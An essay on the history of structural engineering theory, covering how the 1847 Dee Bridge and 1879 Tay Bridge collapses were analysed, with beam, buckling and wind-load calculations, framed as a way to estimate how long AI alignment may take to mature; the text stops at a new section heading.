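# How bridge collapses shaped structural engineering theory, and what that implies for AI alignment

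## How bridges were designed before there was a theory, and how to date understanding

Structural engineering theory, the mechanics that lets a designer calculate in advance how a bridge or other structure will behave under load, is fairly young. Builders put up stone bridges for some two thousand years without it, and as late as the 1840s many engineers sized a bridge by rule of thumb, by copying an older bridge, or by testing the parts. Calculation took over during the next century and a half, and several advances in the theory followed failures. The best known of these failures are the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907), the Tacoma Narrows Bridge (1940), the Silver Bridge (1967), a group of steel box-girder bridges (1969–1971) and the London Millennium Bridge (2000), which swayed under a crowd of walkers but did not fall.

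Younger fields have borrowed this history as a model. In *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, Mary Shaw, a software researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses bridges as her model. She describes a craft that becomes a trade, whose problems then give rise to a science. The bridge record might also help us estimate how long AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, will take to mature, and whether anyone could speed that up. It can help only if its dates have a definite meaning, and establishing them requires a little mechanics.

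### Tension, compression and bending

A load on a structure puts the material in compression where it is squeezed and in tension where it is pulled apart. William Pole explained the main kinds of bridge in these terms in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, a biography of the Victorian railway engineer. An arch is in compression along its whole curve, and its ends push outwards against the abutments, the heavy masonry on either bank. The chain of a suspension bridge is the same curve upside down. It is in tension along its whole length, and its ends pull inwards, so they need anchoring in the ground. A beam, or girder, is a straight member resting on two supports. As it bends under a load, its upper part shortens and its lower part stretches, so the top is in compression and the bottom is in tension. These two forces are equal and balance inside the beam, so the supports only have to carry weight.

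A beam's bending strength grows with its cross-sectional area multiplied by its depth. A plank 20 centimetres by 5 therefore carries four times as much weight on edge as it does lying flat.

A brittle material, such as stone or cast iron, hardly stretches before it snaps, while a ductile one, such as wrought iron or steel, stretches a good deal first. Chest of Books' *Relative Strength Of Cast And Malleable Iron* reports that cast iron may snap in an instant, while wrought iron starts to stretch at half its breaking weight and keeps stretching until it breaks. Cast iron is much stronger under compression, however. In experiments by the Manchester investigators Eaton Hodgkinson and William Fairbairn, it bore nearly 50 tons per square inch, whereas wrought iron gives way at about 12. Cast iron is therefore a good material for an arch, which is compressed, but a bad one for the bottom of a beam,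 which is stretched. Pole added that large castings almost always contain hidden flaws, and that making them thicker helped little because the added metal brought more flaws.

Engineers also distinguish the dead load, the weight of the structure itself, from the live load, the weight of the traffic on it. A moving load can do more harm than a static load of the same weight, because it arrives suddenly, makes the structure vibrate and returns thousands of times. In a stone road bridge, the dead load is usually much larger than any other load. Railways changed this by replacing the coach and horses with a fast locomotive, on bridges that had to be level and stiff. Stephenson estimated that Britain had built at least 25,000 railway bridges by 1856.

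The factor of safety is the load a structure should be able to bear divided by the load its designer expects it to carry. A girder that ought to break at 60 tons and carries 10 has a factor of 6. Chest of Books' *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel* lists a factor of 3 for wrought-iron girders under a dead load, 6 for them under a live load, and 10 for cast-iron pillars exposed to sideways shocks. The margin covers what the designer does not know, such as flaws, poor workmanship or a mistake in the theory.

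But a safety margin only protects against the failure modes, or physically distinct ways of failing, that the designer had in mind. A slender column with a factor of 6 against crushing may still buckle, bending suddenly sideways under compression, at a small fraction of the crushing load.

### Proportion, precedent and proof loading

Before there was a theory, designers mostly made each part a fixed fraction of the span instead of calculating forces. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) collects late Gothic rules that set the wall of a church choir at a tenth of the span of its vault and the buttress at three tenths. In *Libro IV*, the fourth book of his treatise on building, the fifteenth-century Italian architect Leon Battista Alberti wrote that no stone in the arch of a stone bridge should be thinner than a tenth of the span, and that the span should be between four and six times the thickness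 of the pier.

For a semicircular arch spanning 18 metres, Alberti's rule requires an arch ring at least 1.8 metres thick and piers between 3 and 4.5 metres thick. These dimensions do not depend on the strength of the stone or the traffic.

For masonry this is close to right, and Huerta explains why. Each stone in an arch passes its load to the next, and the path of these forces is called the line of thrust. Stones can push on one another but can hardly pull, so the line has to stay inside the masonry. Where it touches the edge, the joint opens like a hinge, and an arch with enough hinges collapses. The thinnest semicircular ring that can contain the line has a thickness of about one eighteenth of the span, or 1 metre in this example. Alberti's 1.8 metres is nearly double that, close to the factor of 2 that Huerta gives as usual for arches.

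The stability of a masonry arch depends on its shape, and crushing hardly matters. For an 18-metre arch in medium sandstone, Huerta calculates that keeping the stress within safe limits would add only 80 millimetres to the 1-metre minimum thickness. Because shape does not depend on size, the same ratio of thickness to span works for a span of 10 metres or 100. A builder can therefore test an arch in small blocks and safely scale it up. In *Block models of the masonry arch and vault*, Huerta gives this as part of the reason masonry advanced so far without a theory.

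Traffic makes the proportion slightly less accurate, because a given cart is a bigger share of the total load on a small bridge than on a large one. Small bridges therefore need relatively thicker arches. *Arch bridge design in eighteenth century France* credits Henri Gautier with the first rule to allow for this, in 1717, though it was too cautious. GlobalSpec's *The Science Of Structural Engineering* reproduces Gautier's list of five unsolved difficulties, which include the thickness of the piers and of the arch ring, both of which Alberti's rule had simply prescribed. Jean-Rodolphe Perronet produced a better rule in 1748 and justified it by comparison with more than 200 existing bridges. It was used for over a century, but it was fitted to bridges that had stood and did not explain how a bridge falls.

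Perronet did know some mechanics, which let him build thinner piers. He saw that the outward pushes of two equal arches cancel at the pier between them, so the pier carries only weight. Linda Hall Library's *Bridges* describes his Pont de Neuilly as having 128-foot spans on piers only 13 feet thick, where Alberti would have wanted at least 21. But if one arch fell, nothing would balance the push of the arches next to it.

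Design by proportion fails mainly with beams. Galileo pointed out in 1638 that doubling every dimension of a structure increases its weight eightfold but the area of its cross-sections only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. Huerta objects that Galileo applied this "square-cube law" to temples and palaces too, where stresses are so low that it makes no difference. The main piers of St Peter's in Rome, for example, carry about 1.7 newtons per square millimetre, while a medium sandstone crushes at around 20. An iron girder has no such reserve of strength, so scaling up a sound girder by the mason's method produces a weak one.

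Precedent was the other main source of designs. Andrea Palladio, the sixteenth-century architect, wrote in *Book III Ways, Bridges, Piazzas & Xisti* that there was "much more to be learnt from good examples" than from words, and he filled the book with measured drawings. In *Of the Bridge of Vicenza that is over the Bacchiglione*, he recorded that the old bridge had a middle arch of 30 feet, side arches of 22½ feet, and piers about a sixth of the larger span. The Association for Preservation Technology reports that one early American bridge builder, who had no training as an engineer, took his truss (a frame of straight members joined in triangles) from a drawing in Palladio.

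A successful precedent shows that the old bridge was strong enough, but not how much strength it had left. Petroski (2007) writes in *Why Things Break* that after a type of bridge has served well for some years, engineers tend to use it for longer spans with lower factors of safety. He regards this as a natural trend for structures of all kinds.

Finally, makers or buyers used proof loading, which means putting a test load on a part before relying on it. Chest of Books' *Examination Of Castings* recommends testing iron pipes at four or five times their working pressure, and loading a sample of small girders until they break. Such tests are good at catching bad castings, but they cannot reveal damage that builds up over years of traffic.

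### What theory existed by the 1840s

Galileo was also the first to ask how much load will break a beam of given dimensions. He imagined a beam sticking out of a wall and breaking by turning about its lower edge, with the whole cross-section in tension. He calculated its bending resistance as *S* × *h*/2, where *S* is the force needed to pull the beam apart lengthwise and *h* is its depth.

Galileo's formula has the right form but the wrong constant. In a beam that projects from a wall and is equally stiff in tension and compression, the pull is greatest at the top face, falls to zero at mid-depth, and becomes an equal push at the bottom face. When the top face reaches its breaking stress, the average stress in the stretched half of the section is half that value, so the total pull is *S*/4. The matching push acts two thirds of the depth away, so the resistance is *S*/4 × 2*h*/3, or *S* ×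 *h*/6. Galileo's formula gives three times the real strength of such a beam.

Correcting Galileo's error took more than a century. Robert Hooke published the law that stretch is proportional to load in 1678, and two years later Edme Mariotte's experiments showed that some fibres of a loaded beam lengthen while others shorten. Huerta dates the first correct analysis to Antoine Parent in 1713 and the first complete one to Charles-Augustin Coulomb in 1773. Coulomb's paper was printed in 1776, and Fordham uses that date in his 1938 survey, *The History of the Theory of Structures*, to count 138 years from Galileo's problem to its solution. Some handbooks still contained Galileo's error after 1800, and in 1817 Peter Barlow, a professor at the Royal Military Academy in Woolwich, was still publishing a wrong theory of his own.

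Columns also had a theory. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out the smallest force that will make a column bend sideways. In 1840 Hodgkinson was still testing iron pillars, partly to find out whether Euler's result was "capable of being rendered practically useful".

Claude-Louis Navier, who taught at the French state school for bridge and road engineers, brought theory within reach of builders with a set of lectures published in 1826. Kurrer (2008), in *The History of the Theory of Structures*, ends his "preparatory period" in 1825 because design until then was mainly empirical, though many of the theories already existed. Builders had relied on tables of the loads that timber beams of various sizes would carry. Tardini, in *Evaluating the Load Bearing Capacity of Wood Elements*, also treats Navier as the first to state the correct solution simply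 enough for practice. In Britain, Thomas Tredgold wrote a practical essay on cast iron in 1822. Hodgkinson took up Coulomb's theory, ran his own tests on beams, and in 1830, as Grace's Guide records, published an improved cross-section with much more metal in the bottom flange, where cast iron is weak.

An engineer of the 1840s could estimate the static load that would break a simple iron beam, but few relied on such sums, partly because the best theory was French and recent, while the English books were unreliable. The formulas also needed a value for the strength of the iron, which varied from one casting to the next. Building Conservation's *An Iron Will* describes foundry workers disguising bad castings with "Beaumont's Egg", a paste of beeswax, rosin, iron borings and lamp black. The theory also covered only simple members under steady loads, while railway engineers were building girders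 from several pieces and two kinds of iron and running locomotives over them.

The theory was good enough when engineers combined it with tests. For the Conway bridge in Wales, a 400-foot wrought-iron tube that trains ran through, engineers calculated that the middle would sag 8.65 inches. Fordham gives the actual figure as 8.25 inches. The calculation relied on a long programme of experiments by Fairbairn and Hodgkinson. Engineers ran no comparable programme for ordinary girders.

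### Four dates and two lags

When did engineers understand how a beam breaks? One could defend 1713, 1776 or 1826. Shaw's rough chronology has good theories by 1700, formal analysis of a bridge by 1850 and a systematic theory by 1950. These dates do not really conflict, because they belong to different events: somebody finds the answer, specialists accept it, ordinary designers use it. "Understood" can mean any of these, and a writer who picks whichever is convenient can make a field look quick or slow. Each bridge failure therefore needs four dates:

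1. First published knowledge or warning: the earliest publication that describes the failure mode, or reports it in a laboratory or a smaller structure.
2. Collapse.
3. Accepted predictive explanation: the point at which specialists generally accept a theory that, given the drawings and the loads, would have predicted the failure.
4. Routine design rule: the point at which a code, standard or common textbook method makes ordinary designers check for it.

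The explanation lag is the time from a collapse to an accepted predictive explanation. If the theory was already accepted when the bridge fell, the lag is zero, and the engineers had not used what was known. The adoption lag is the time from when the knowledge is first published to when it becomes a routine design rule, and it can be long even when the explanation lag is zero.

A failure mode has an accepted explanation once a competent designer could use it to calculate the danger in advance, even if investigators still disagree about what caused a particular accident. That disagreement may never end. Petroski calls failure analyses hypotheses heaped on hypotheses, because the structure is gone and the evidence is incomplete, and he notes that investigators were still proposing new causes for the Dee Bridge collapse some 160 years later.

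The date of first knowledge is the least certain of the four. The adoption lag for beams is 188 years if measured from Galileo's question in 1638 to Navier's lectures, but 113 if measured from Parent's correct answer. Hindsight also pushes the date earlier. After a collapse, somebody usually finds what looks like a prediction of it in an old paper, but nobody looks for warnings that weren't followed by a collapse, so adoption lags will tend to look longer than they felt at the time. For example, Building Conservation cites research by Tom Swailes on nine collapses of cast-iron beams in buildings, including mills, a prison and a college dining hall, between 1824 and 1869. It is a matter of judgement whether a beam failure in a building in 1824 should count as a warning to the designer of a railway bridge.

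## The Dee Bridge, 1847: cast-iron girders and moving trains

Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester opened to local traffic in November 1846. On 24 May 1847 one of its girders broke under a passenger train, and five people died. The beam theory of the day was enough to show that the girders had too small a safety margin. But the girder may have failed in a way that engineers had no theory for until half a century later.

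### The trussed girder

Stephenson first planned five arches on heavy masonry piers. According to *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013), engineers doubted that the riverbed would bear the piers, so he switched to three straight spans of 98 feet. Each track ran between two girders. Founders could not cast beams much longer than 35 feet, so each girder consisted of three castings bolted end to end.

Flat wrought-iron bars ran along both sides of the girder, low beside the middle casting and sloping up to brackets on top of the two ends. Engineers called this a trussed girder. They expected the wrought iron to take some of the tension and to hold the pieces together if a casting cracked. Railways had used such girders since about 1830, as Petroski notes, and the Dee's were the longest yet.

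The bars probably did little of this. A bar takes up load only as it stretches, and Stephenson had anchored these to the girder itself, so they could stretch only as the girder bent. Brittle iron breaks before it bends far. Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* argues that the bars even did harm. A bar in tension squeezes the girder lengthwise, and if it pulls on the ends above mid-depth, as these did, it also bends the girder downwards. This bending adds compression at the top and tension at the bottom.

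Ordinary statics confirms this for the outer castings, where the bars ran high. In the middle the bars ran low, and a tight bar there would have reduced the stress in the bottom of the girder. But Captain John Simmons of the Royal Engineers, who inspected the bridge after the accident, found the bars loose.

The floor's oak joists added to the strain on each girder because they rested on the inner side of its bottom flange, the broad plate along its base. Every train therefore tended to twist the girder about its long axis. The foundry had tested the girders with the load centred, so its tests did not reproduce this twisting.

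### The girder's strength by Hodgkinson's rule

Eaton Hodgkinson's rule for cast-iron beams lets us check the girder as if it had no bars and no twist. A weight *W* at the middle of a span *L* bends the beam with a moment (a force times its lever arm) of *WL*/4. The bottom flange resists in tension, with a lever arm of roughly the beam's depth *d*. If the flange has an area *a* and the iron tears at a stress *f*, the beam breaks when *WL*/4 = *fad*. Hodgkinson's tests put 4*f* at about 26, in tons and inches, so the breaking weight is

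*W* = 26*ad*/*L*

The Dee girders were 45 inches deep, with a bottom flange 24 inches wide and 2½ inches thick, an area of 60 square inches. For a span of 1,176 inches, the rule gives 26 × 60 × 45 / 1,176, or about 60 tons. Henry Robertson, an engineer, calculated 61¼ tons for the inquest using one of Hodgkinson's formulas.

Robertson also added up the load on a pair of girders, converting each part to an equivalent weight at mid-span. A load spread evenly along a beam bends it half as much as the same load at the middle. The timber floor and rails came to nearly 10 tons, the engine and tender to 32, and the stone ballast that workmen had spread that afternoon to 12½. The total was a little over 54 tons, or 27 per girder. He left out the weight of the girders, roughly 22 tons each, which adds the equivalent of 11 tons per girder.

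A girder expected to break at 60 tons was therefore carrying about 38, a factor of safety of 1.6. Velez gives about 1.5 for the cast iron alone. Robertson told the inquest that the usual factor was 3 or 4. Stephenson was relying on the wrought-iron bars to make up the difference, but he had no way to calculate how much they contributed.

A competent designer could therefore have seen in 1846 that the margin was much too thin. But with a safety factor of 1.6, the bridge should by calculation still have stood, so something else must have eliminated the remaining margin.

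### The collapse and the inquest

William Fairbairn, who had investigated several buildings in which trussed girders failed, warned Stephenson at a meeting of the Institution of Civil Engineers that the bars could not reinforce the iron. National Transport Trust's *Dee Bridge Chester* dates this warning to a few months before construction began. General Charles Pasley, the government's railway inspector, also disliked trussed girders but passed the bridge. In American Scientist (2004), Petroski quotes James Sutherland's judgement that Pasley virtually admitted he had passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing.

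One of the bridge's girders cracked early on, and Stephenson blamed a bad casting and replaced the section. Painters working on the bridge saw it sag under trains. One of them measured 5½ inches of sag with his ruler, but apparently nobody told Stephenson.

Stephenson was more worried about fire. Brunel's railway bridge at Hanwell had burned four days before the Dee accident, as Mirli Books' *Brunel's GWR Skew Bridge at Hanwell III Disaster* recounts, and hot cinders could also set fire to the Dee bridge's timber deck. On 24 May Stephenson inspected the bridge and ordered five inches of broken stone to cover the wood. Robertson put the weight at 25 tons, while the official investigators put it at about 18.

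Six trains had crossed safely that day. The evening train reached the third span soon after the workmen finished. The driver felt the rails sink and opened the steam fully. His engine reached the far bank, but the carriages dropped 36 feet to the river, according to the accident report that the University of Liverpool reproduces. The driver went on to the next station to raise the alarm, then drove back over the undamaged track to stop other trains.

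At the inquest Stephenson argued that the train had come off the rails and struck the girder sideways. Three prominent engineers supported him. Hansard's *Railway Accidents* records that one of them, Joseph Locke, said the fragments proved a side blow. The evidence was against them. The tender, the fuel wagon behind the engine, had left the rails, but its marks were on the stonework at the far end, where the engine had dragged it clear of the falling span. Thomas Jones, a milkman watching from another bridge about 700 yards away, swore that he saw a crack open in the middle of the girder, from the bottom upwards, while the train was still on it.

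The jury called the deaths accidental but rejected a side blow as the cause. It found that the girder had been too weak for fast trains, and that more than a hundred similar bridges, in use or under construction, were unsafe. Stephenson offered some alterations to appease the public. The foreman, Sir Edward Walker, replied that he would not travel over the bridge.

### Why the girder broke

The jury gave the simplest explanation, that the bottom flange tore in tension because the load was too great for brittle iron. This fits what Jones saw, and the extra ballast explains why the girder broke that evening. But iron of the strength Hodgkinson measured should have held. The explanation therefore works only if the casting was also bad, and Simmons found no sign of defective construction.

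Petroski proposed in 1994 that the girder buckled. An Engineer's Aspect's *The Dee Railway Bridge Disaster of 1847* (2009) quotes his account, in which the compressed top flange behaved like a column and bent out sideways. Engineers call this lateral torsional buckling. When a deep, narrow beam bends downwards, its compressed edge can escape the load by bowing to one side, and the whole beam twists as it goes. For a beam bent equally along its length and held upright at its ends, the simplest version of the theory gives the moment at which this happens:

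*M* = (π/*L*) × √(*EI* × *GJ*)

Here *EI* is the beam's stiffness against sideways bending and *GJ* its stiffness against twisting. The formula does not include the strength of the iron, so stronger iron would not have helped.

The formula also shows why shorter bridges gave no warning. If a designer triples the span and keeps the same cross-section, the weight that tears the bottom flange falls to a third. The weight that buckles the beam falls to a ninth, because the buckling moment falls to a third and a given weight produces three times the moment on the longer span. Buckling can therefore be irrelevant to a 30-foot girder but determine how much a 98-foot girder can carry. Designers could not learn this from Hodgkinson's rule, which takes no account of the top flange. A designer who followed it would put his iron into the bottom flange and keep the top one narrow, which made buckling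 more likely.

Some physical evidence supports buckling. Robertson told the inquest that the metal bulged at the top of the break, and he concluded that the top flange had failed first, in compression. Cast iron is so strong in compression that simple crushing seems unlikely, but a flange bending sideways could well have left such a bulge. The National Transport Trust objects that buckling does not explain the brittle cracking. This objection seems weak, since a cast-iron girder that bent far enough sideways would snap. Jones's testimony is a better objection, though he was a long way off. The cross-ties between the girders would also have given some sideways support, which the formula leaves out.

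Peter Lewis and Colin Gagg, specialists in materials, have argued that the girder failed from fatigue, the growth of a crack under repeated loads. The girders had a decorative moulding, called a cavetto, with sharp corners where the upright web met the flange. Lewis and Gagg made a clear plastic scale model of the section, bent one side of its lower flange as the joists had done, and examined it in polarised light, which makes stress visible. The stress was concentrated at the corners of the moulding. On their account, a small flaw there grew with each train until the girder broke under the weight of the ballast and the evening train.

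The bridge's history partly supports them. Trains weighing about 90 tons in total crossed it during its inspection in 1846. If most of that weight was on one span at once, the girders carried a heavier load then than on the day they failed, so they must have lost strength in between. But parts of the broken girder were lost in the river, and nobody has identified a fatigue crack on the original iron.

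These explanations are compatible. A crack at the moulding would have weakened the bottom flange while the off-centre floor twisted the girder. In 2007 Petroski described buckling as the prevailing explanation of recent decades, but the surviving evidence does not establish the cause. The girder had so little safety margin that any of these mechanisms might have been enough to make it fail.

### The Royal Commission's experiments

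In June 1847 Edward Strutt, the head of the Railway Commissioners, told Parliament that engineers knew enough about cast iron under steady pressure but too little about heavy weights crossing it at speed. His board asked every railway for a list of its cast-iron bridges, according to Hansard, and advised the companies to prop up any doubtful ones and run trains over them slowly. In August the government appointed a Royal Commission to run experiments.

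In one set of experiments, a machine repeatedly bent cast-iron bars. Bars bent to a third of their breaking deflection survived 10,000 bends, while bars bent to half of it broke in fewer than 900. By Robertson's figures, each train that crossed before the ballast was added took a Dee girder to about half its breaking load. At six trains a day, the bridge had carried roughly a thousand trains since it opened. The comparison is loose, because the girder never unloaded completely and two tracks shared the trains, but it makes fatigue within seven months believable.

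The Commission's other question was whether a moving load does more damage than a resting one. George Gabriel Stokes, a Cambridge mathematician, describes the apparatus at the start of *Discussion of a Differential Equation relating to the Breaking of Railway Bridges*. A loaded carriage ran at various speeds across a pair of iron bars nine feet long, which the experimenters had made slight to enlarge the effect. In one series, a load of 1,120 pounds made the bars sag 0.6 inches at rest, 0.8 inches at 10 miles an hour, and 1.5 inches at 30 miles an hour. Breaking the bars took a resting load of 4,150 pounds, but only 1,778 pounds at 30 miles an hour.

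This raised the question of whether a fast train more than doubled the strain on a real bridge. Robert Willis, a member of the Commission, wrote down the equation for a weight crossing a beam and asked Stokes to solve it. *Railway*, an article in a Victorian reference work, gives the derivation.

Take a beam of length 2*a*, and a weight of mass *M* that crosses it at a steady speed *V*. Let *x* be the weight's distance from one end and *y* its depth below the level of the supports. A weight *W* resting at *x* makes the beam sag beneath it by

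*y* = *cW*(2*ax* − *x*²)²

where *c* depends on the stiffness of the beam. Read the other way round, this gives the beam's upward push for any amount of sag. If *S* is the sag when the weight rests at mid-span, then *S* = *cMga*⁴, which fixes *c*. The weight's downward acceleration is gravity minus the beam's push divided by *M*. Since the speed is steady, distance can replace time, and the result is

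d²*y*/d*x*² = *g*/*V*² − (*ga*⁴/*V*²*S*) × *y*/(2*ax* − *x*²)²

The equation has no simple general solution. Stokes showed that its solution depends on one number, β = *ga*²/(4*V*²*S*), which is large for a long, stiff bridge and a slow train. When β is large, the train's motion increases the sag at mid-span by a fraction of about 1/β. This happens because the weight follows a dip as it crosses, so it presses harder on the bridge, just as a car presses harder on the road at the bottom of a hollow.

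For the test bars at 30 miles an hour, β is about 1.7. For the Dee Bridge at the same speed, with a resting sag of 3 inches, it is about 40, so motion adds only 2 or 3 per cent to the sag. The equation ignores the mass of the beam, which in a real bridge was about as great as that of the train. *Railway* gives a rough table that allows for the beam's mass and puts the increase at about 12 per cent. The surviving spans sagged less when Simmons drove a locomotive over them than when it stood still.

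The jury was therefore probably wrong to emphasize speed so much. Speed had a real effect, but it was small in a long bridge, and a factor of safety of 3 or 4 would easily have covered it. In 1849 the Commission recommended a factor of at least 6 for railway bridges.

### Brunel's objection and the later failures

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway, thought the inquiry was a mistake. He wrote to the Commission that official rules would turn "the prejudices or errors of today" into law. He expected that leading engineers would be too busy to fight the rules and would give up on improvements, while incompetent ones could follow them to the letter and still blunder. He added that nobody could foresee how materials would change, and that cast iron might one day be more trustworthy than wrought iron, though he avoided the cast iron of his own day whenever he could.

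Brunel's fears proved partly justified. In 1864 Fairbairn complained that the Board of Trade's stress limit for iron bridges, 5 tons per square inch, was vague and did not distinguish between tension and compression.

Railways quickly gave up trussed girders and propped up those they already had, including one over the Ouse at York where, according to Thorpe's *An early railway disaster in the parliamentary papers*, the pockets for the props are still visible. At the Dee, timber supports divided each long span into three short ones. Plain cast-iron girders stayed in use, however, and more of them broke, at Bull Bridge and Wootton around 1860, near Carlisle in 1875, and at Inverythan in Scotland in 1882, where five people died. The usual cause was a flaw hidden inside the casting.

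An express train broke a cast-iron girder in a bridge at Norwood Junction, south London, on 1 May 1891. Nobody died. The railway had rebuilt the bridge in 1859, ten years after the Commission reported, but even a flawless girder of that design would have fallen short of the Board of Trade's safety margins. In 1876 a derailed engine had broken two identical girders in the same bridge, and the company had ignored the Board's recommendation to install stronger ones. After the 1891 accident Sir John Fowler examined the company's other bridges and found them no better or worse than those on similar lines. The Board asked every railway for details of its cast-iron bridges under the track, much as its predecessor had done in 1847. There were thousands, and the companies gradually replaced most of them.

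The rules do not seem to have held back progress. The margin in the rule was sensible, but the Board could not make a company replace an old bridge. Brunel was right that following a rule does not guarantee safety, since a girder designed to a factor of 6 can still have a hidden hole in the iron. But the better cast iron he imagined never came. Builders switched to wrought iron and then to steel, and the Commission's rule did not stop them.

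### The four dates

The dates depend on which failure mode one blames. Ludwig Prandtl in Germany and A. G. M. Michell in Australia independently published the theory of lateral torsional buckling in 1899. By the 1920s, American specifications set a lower permitted stress for beams with long, narrow compressed flanges.

| | Too little bending strength | Lateral torsional buckling |
|---|---|---|
| First published knowledge | 1830 (Hodgkinson) | 1899 (Prandtl, Michell) |
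| Collapse | 1847 | 1847 |
| Accepted predictive explanation | Before the collapse | 1899 |
| Routine design rule | 1849 | By the 1920s |
| Explanation lag | 0 years | 52 years |
| Adoption lag | 19 years | About 25 years |

Fatigue would add a third set of dates, but those belong with the Silver Bridge. For the Dee, the more useful figure for the explanation lag is zero, because engineers could have used Hodgkinson's rule to reject the girder before anyone built it. The 52-year figure is how long engineers had to wait for a theory of buckling in beams. They had stopped building trussed cast-iron girders long before that theory appeared, without knowing exactly why the Dee girder had broken.

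## The Tay Bridge, 1879: how hard the wind pushes

At about 7:15 on the evening of 28 December 1879, the middle of the Tay Bridge fell into the estuary south of Dundee, in Scotland, and took a train with it. All the people aboard, between 59 and 75, died. The bridge was nearly two miles long, the longest in the world, and had carried passengers for only 19 months. A westerly gale was blowing straight across it. The thirteen tall spans over the shipping channel, known as the high girders, all fell, while the other 72 spans, which were lower and shorter, stayed up.

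Thomas Bouch, the designer, had a harder problem than Stephenson had at the Dee, because Stephenson could weigh his trains, while Bouch had to estimate the force of the wind. British engineers disagreed about how large that force could be.

### How wind overturns a tall pier

A surface facing the wind has to stop the air that hits it or turn it aside. If the wind doubles in speed, twice as much air arrives each second, and it arrives twice as fast, so the push is four times as great. Victorian engineers commonly used the formula

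*P* = 0.005*V*²

where *P* is the pressure in pounds per square foot and *V* the speed in miles per hour. The engineer Benjamin Baker, in *The Forth Bridge*, an 1884 lecture, quoted it as the usual assumption. At 66 mph it gives 0.005 × 66², or about 22 pounds per square foot. At 33 mph it gives 5½.

Suppose a 66 mph wind presses on 3,000 square feet of girder, train and ironwork held up by one pier. The total push is 66,000 pounds, or about 29 tons. If it acts 90 feet above the base, its turning effect is 29 × 90, or about 2,600 ton-feet. Only the weight on the pier resists this. Lewis and Reynolds (2002), in *Forensic engineering*, put the girder at nearly 300 tons, the pier at just over 100 and the train at well over 100. These total roughly 500 tons. A solid block of that weight would stay upright on any base wider than about 10½ feet. The experts at the official inquiry calculated that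 toppling a whole pier would take a wind pressure of about 35 pounds per square foot, or 84 mph by the formula.

The pier was a hexagon of six cast-iron columns rather than a solid block, so a column on the windward side could lift before the whole pier went over. A frame of columns can also lean sideways, like a bookcase with no back. Diagonal wrought-iron bars, called ties, braced the columns against this. Two ties crossed in each panel, but a thin bar buckles under very little compression, so only the tie that the wind was stretching resisted the lean.

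### What Bouch allowed for

Sources disagree about how much wind Bouch designed for. According to *Wind Theory*, a page on the mathematician Tom Martin's website, he used 10 pounds per square foot. Other accounts say he made no explicit allowance for wind. Both fit his testimony to the inquiry that he had assumed 10 pounds and therefore made no special provision. By the common formula, 10 pounds corresponds to a wind of only 45 mph. Bouch judged that this pressure would neither lift the columns nor put much force on the ties.

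The evidence of his assistant, Allan Stewart, is harder to reconcile with this. The experts who checked the design after the collapse relied on Stewart in assuming that it allowed for 20 pounds with the usual safety margin. *Wind Theory* mentions an early design for the Tay that used 20 pounds, so Stewart may have been thinking of that one.

The figure of 10 pounds per square foot came from Sir George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, who advised in 1873 on a suspension bridge that Bouch was planning over the Forth, another Scottish estuary. Airy expected pressures of up to 40 pounds in places, but thought 10 a reasonable average over a span of 1,600 feet, because gusts are local. Several leading engineers, including William Barlow, endorsed this. But the high girders of the Tay spanned only about 245 feet, which a gust can easily cover. Airy told the inquiry that his advice had been for the Forth,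 and that 40 pounds could act on an entire span at the Tay. Bouch also cited William Yolland, a government railway inspector, who had told him in 1869 that the Board of Trade required no special allowance for wind on spans under 200 feet.

Higher figures were available. *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages* notes that Bouch had used 30 pounds for a Forth design in 1866. A handbook published that year by William Rankine, a professor of engineering at Glasgow, gave 55 as the highest pressure seen in Britain, and French and American engineers were designing for 40 to 50. But William Pole, Stephenson's biographer and one of Bouch's experts, told the inquiry that he had ignored Rankine's figure because Rankine gave no reference for it, and that he doubted any bridge designer used it.

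### Martin and MacLeod's reconstruction

Martin and Iain MacLeod, a professor of structural engineering, built a computer model of one pier in the 1990s. Martin and MacLeod, in *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster revisited* (2004), summarise the results, and *Wind Theory* carries the sequence through to the collapse:

1. With a train on the bridge, the windward column begins to lift at about 53 mph. Its bolts reach only into the top two courses of masonry, and these come up with it. A photograph of the fifth pier after the accident shows the raised stones.
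2. The lifting throws more load onto the ties for the same wind.
3. The ties break at about 66 mph if they are as weak as the weakest one tested, or at 68 mph if they are of average strength. The first to go is an inner tie in the second tier from the bottom.
4. Its load passes to the tie above, and the failure runs up the pier. The six columns now act as two separate groups of three, with about a third of their former sideways stiffness.
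5. The pier sways until a strong gust breaks a column on the sheltered side, and the girders and train tip over downwind.

The train made the pier easier to overturn, because the wind on the train's side did more to tip the pier than the train's weight did to hold it down. The model also explains why Bouch saw no danger. He had checked the piers for a 45 mph wind, and in the model the danger starts at 53 mph.

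He also overestimated the strength of the ties, counting on 32.5 tons each. After the collapse David Kirkaldy, who ran a testing laboratory in London, pulled five of them apart with their fastenings attached, and they failed at 22.2 tons on average. Every one broke at the lugs, the cast-iron projections on the columns to which the ties were bolted. The foundry had cast the bolt holes with a taper instead of drilling them straight, so each bolt pressed on one edge of the hole and bent the lug as well as pulling it. If the load acts a distance *e* from the middle of a lug of thickness *c*, the greatest stress is 1 + 6*e*/*c* times what an even pull would cause. Martin and MacLeod calculated that a lug with straight holes should have held 59 tons. An *e* of 0.28*c* would reduce that to 22 tons.

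Straight holes would probably not have saved the bridge. When Kirkaldy tested ties without the lugs, the bars tore at their own bolt holes at 25.6 tons. Since the force grows at least as fast as the square of the wind speed, the extra strength would have let the bridge withstand a wind at most 5 mph faster.

The exact wind speeds are uncertain. Martin and Shiels (2026), in *The Tay Bridge disaster of 1879*, say the bracing would need a wind of at least 75 mph to fail. *Wind Theory* claims only that the collapse could have happened in this way.

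### The case for fatigue

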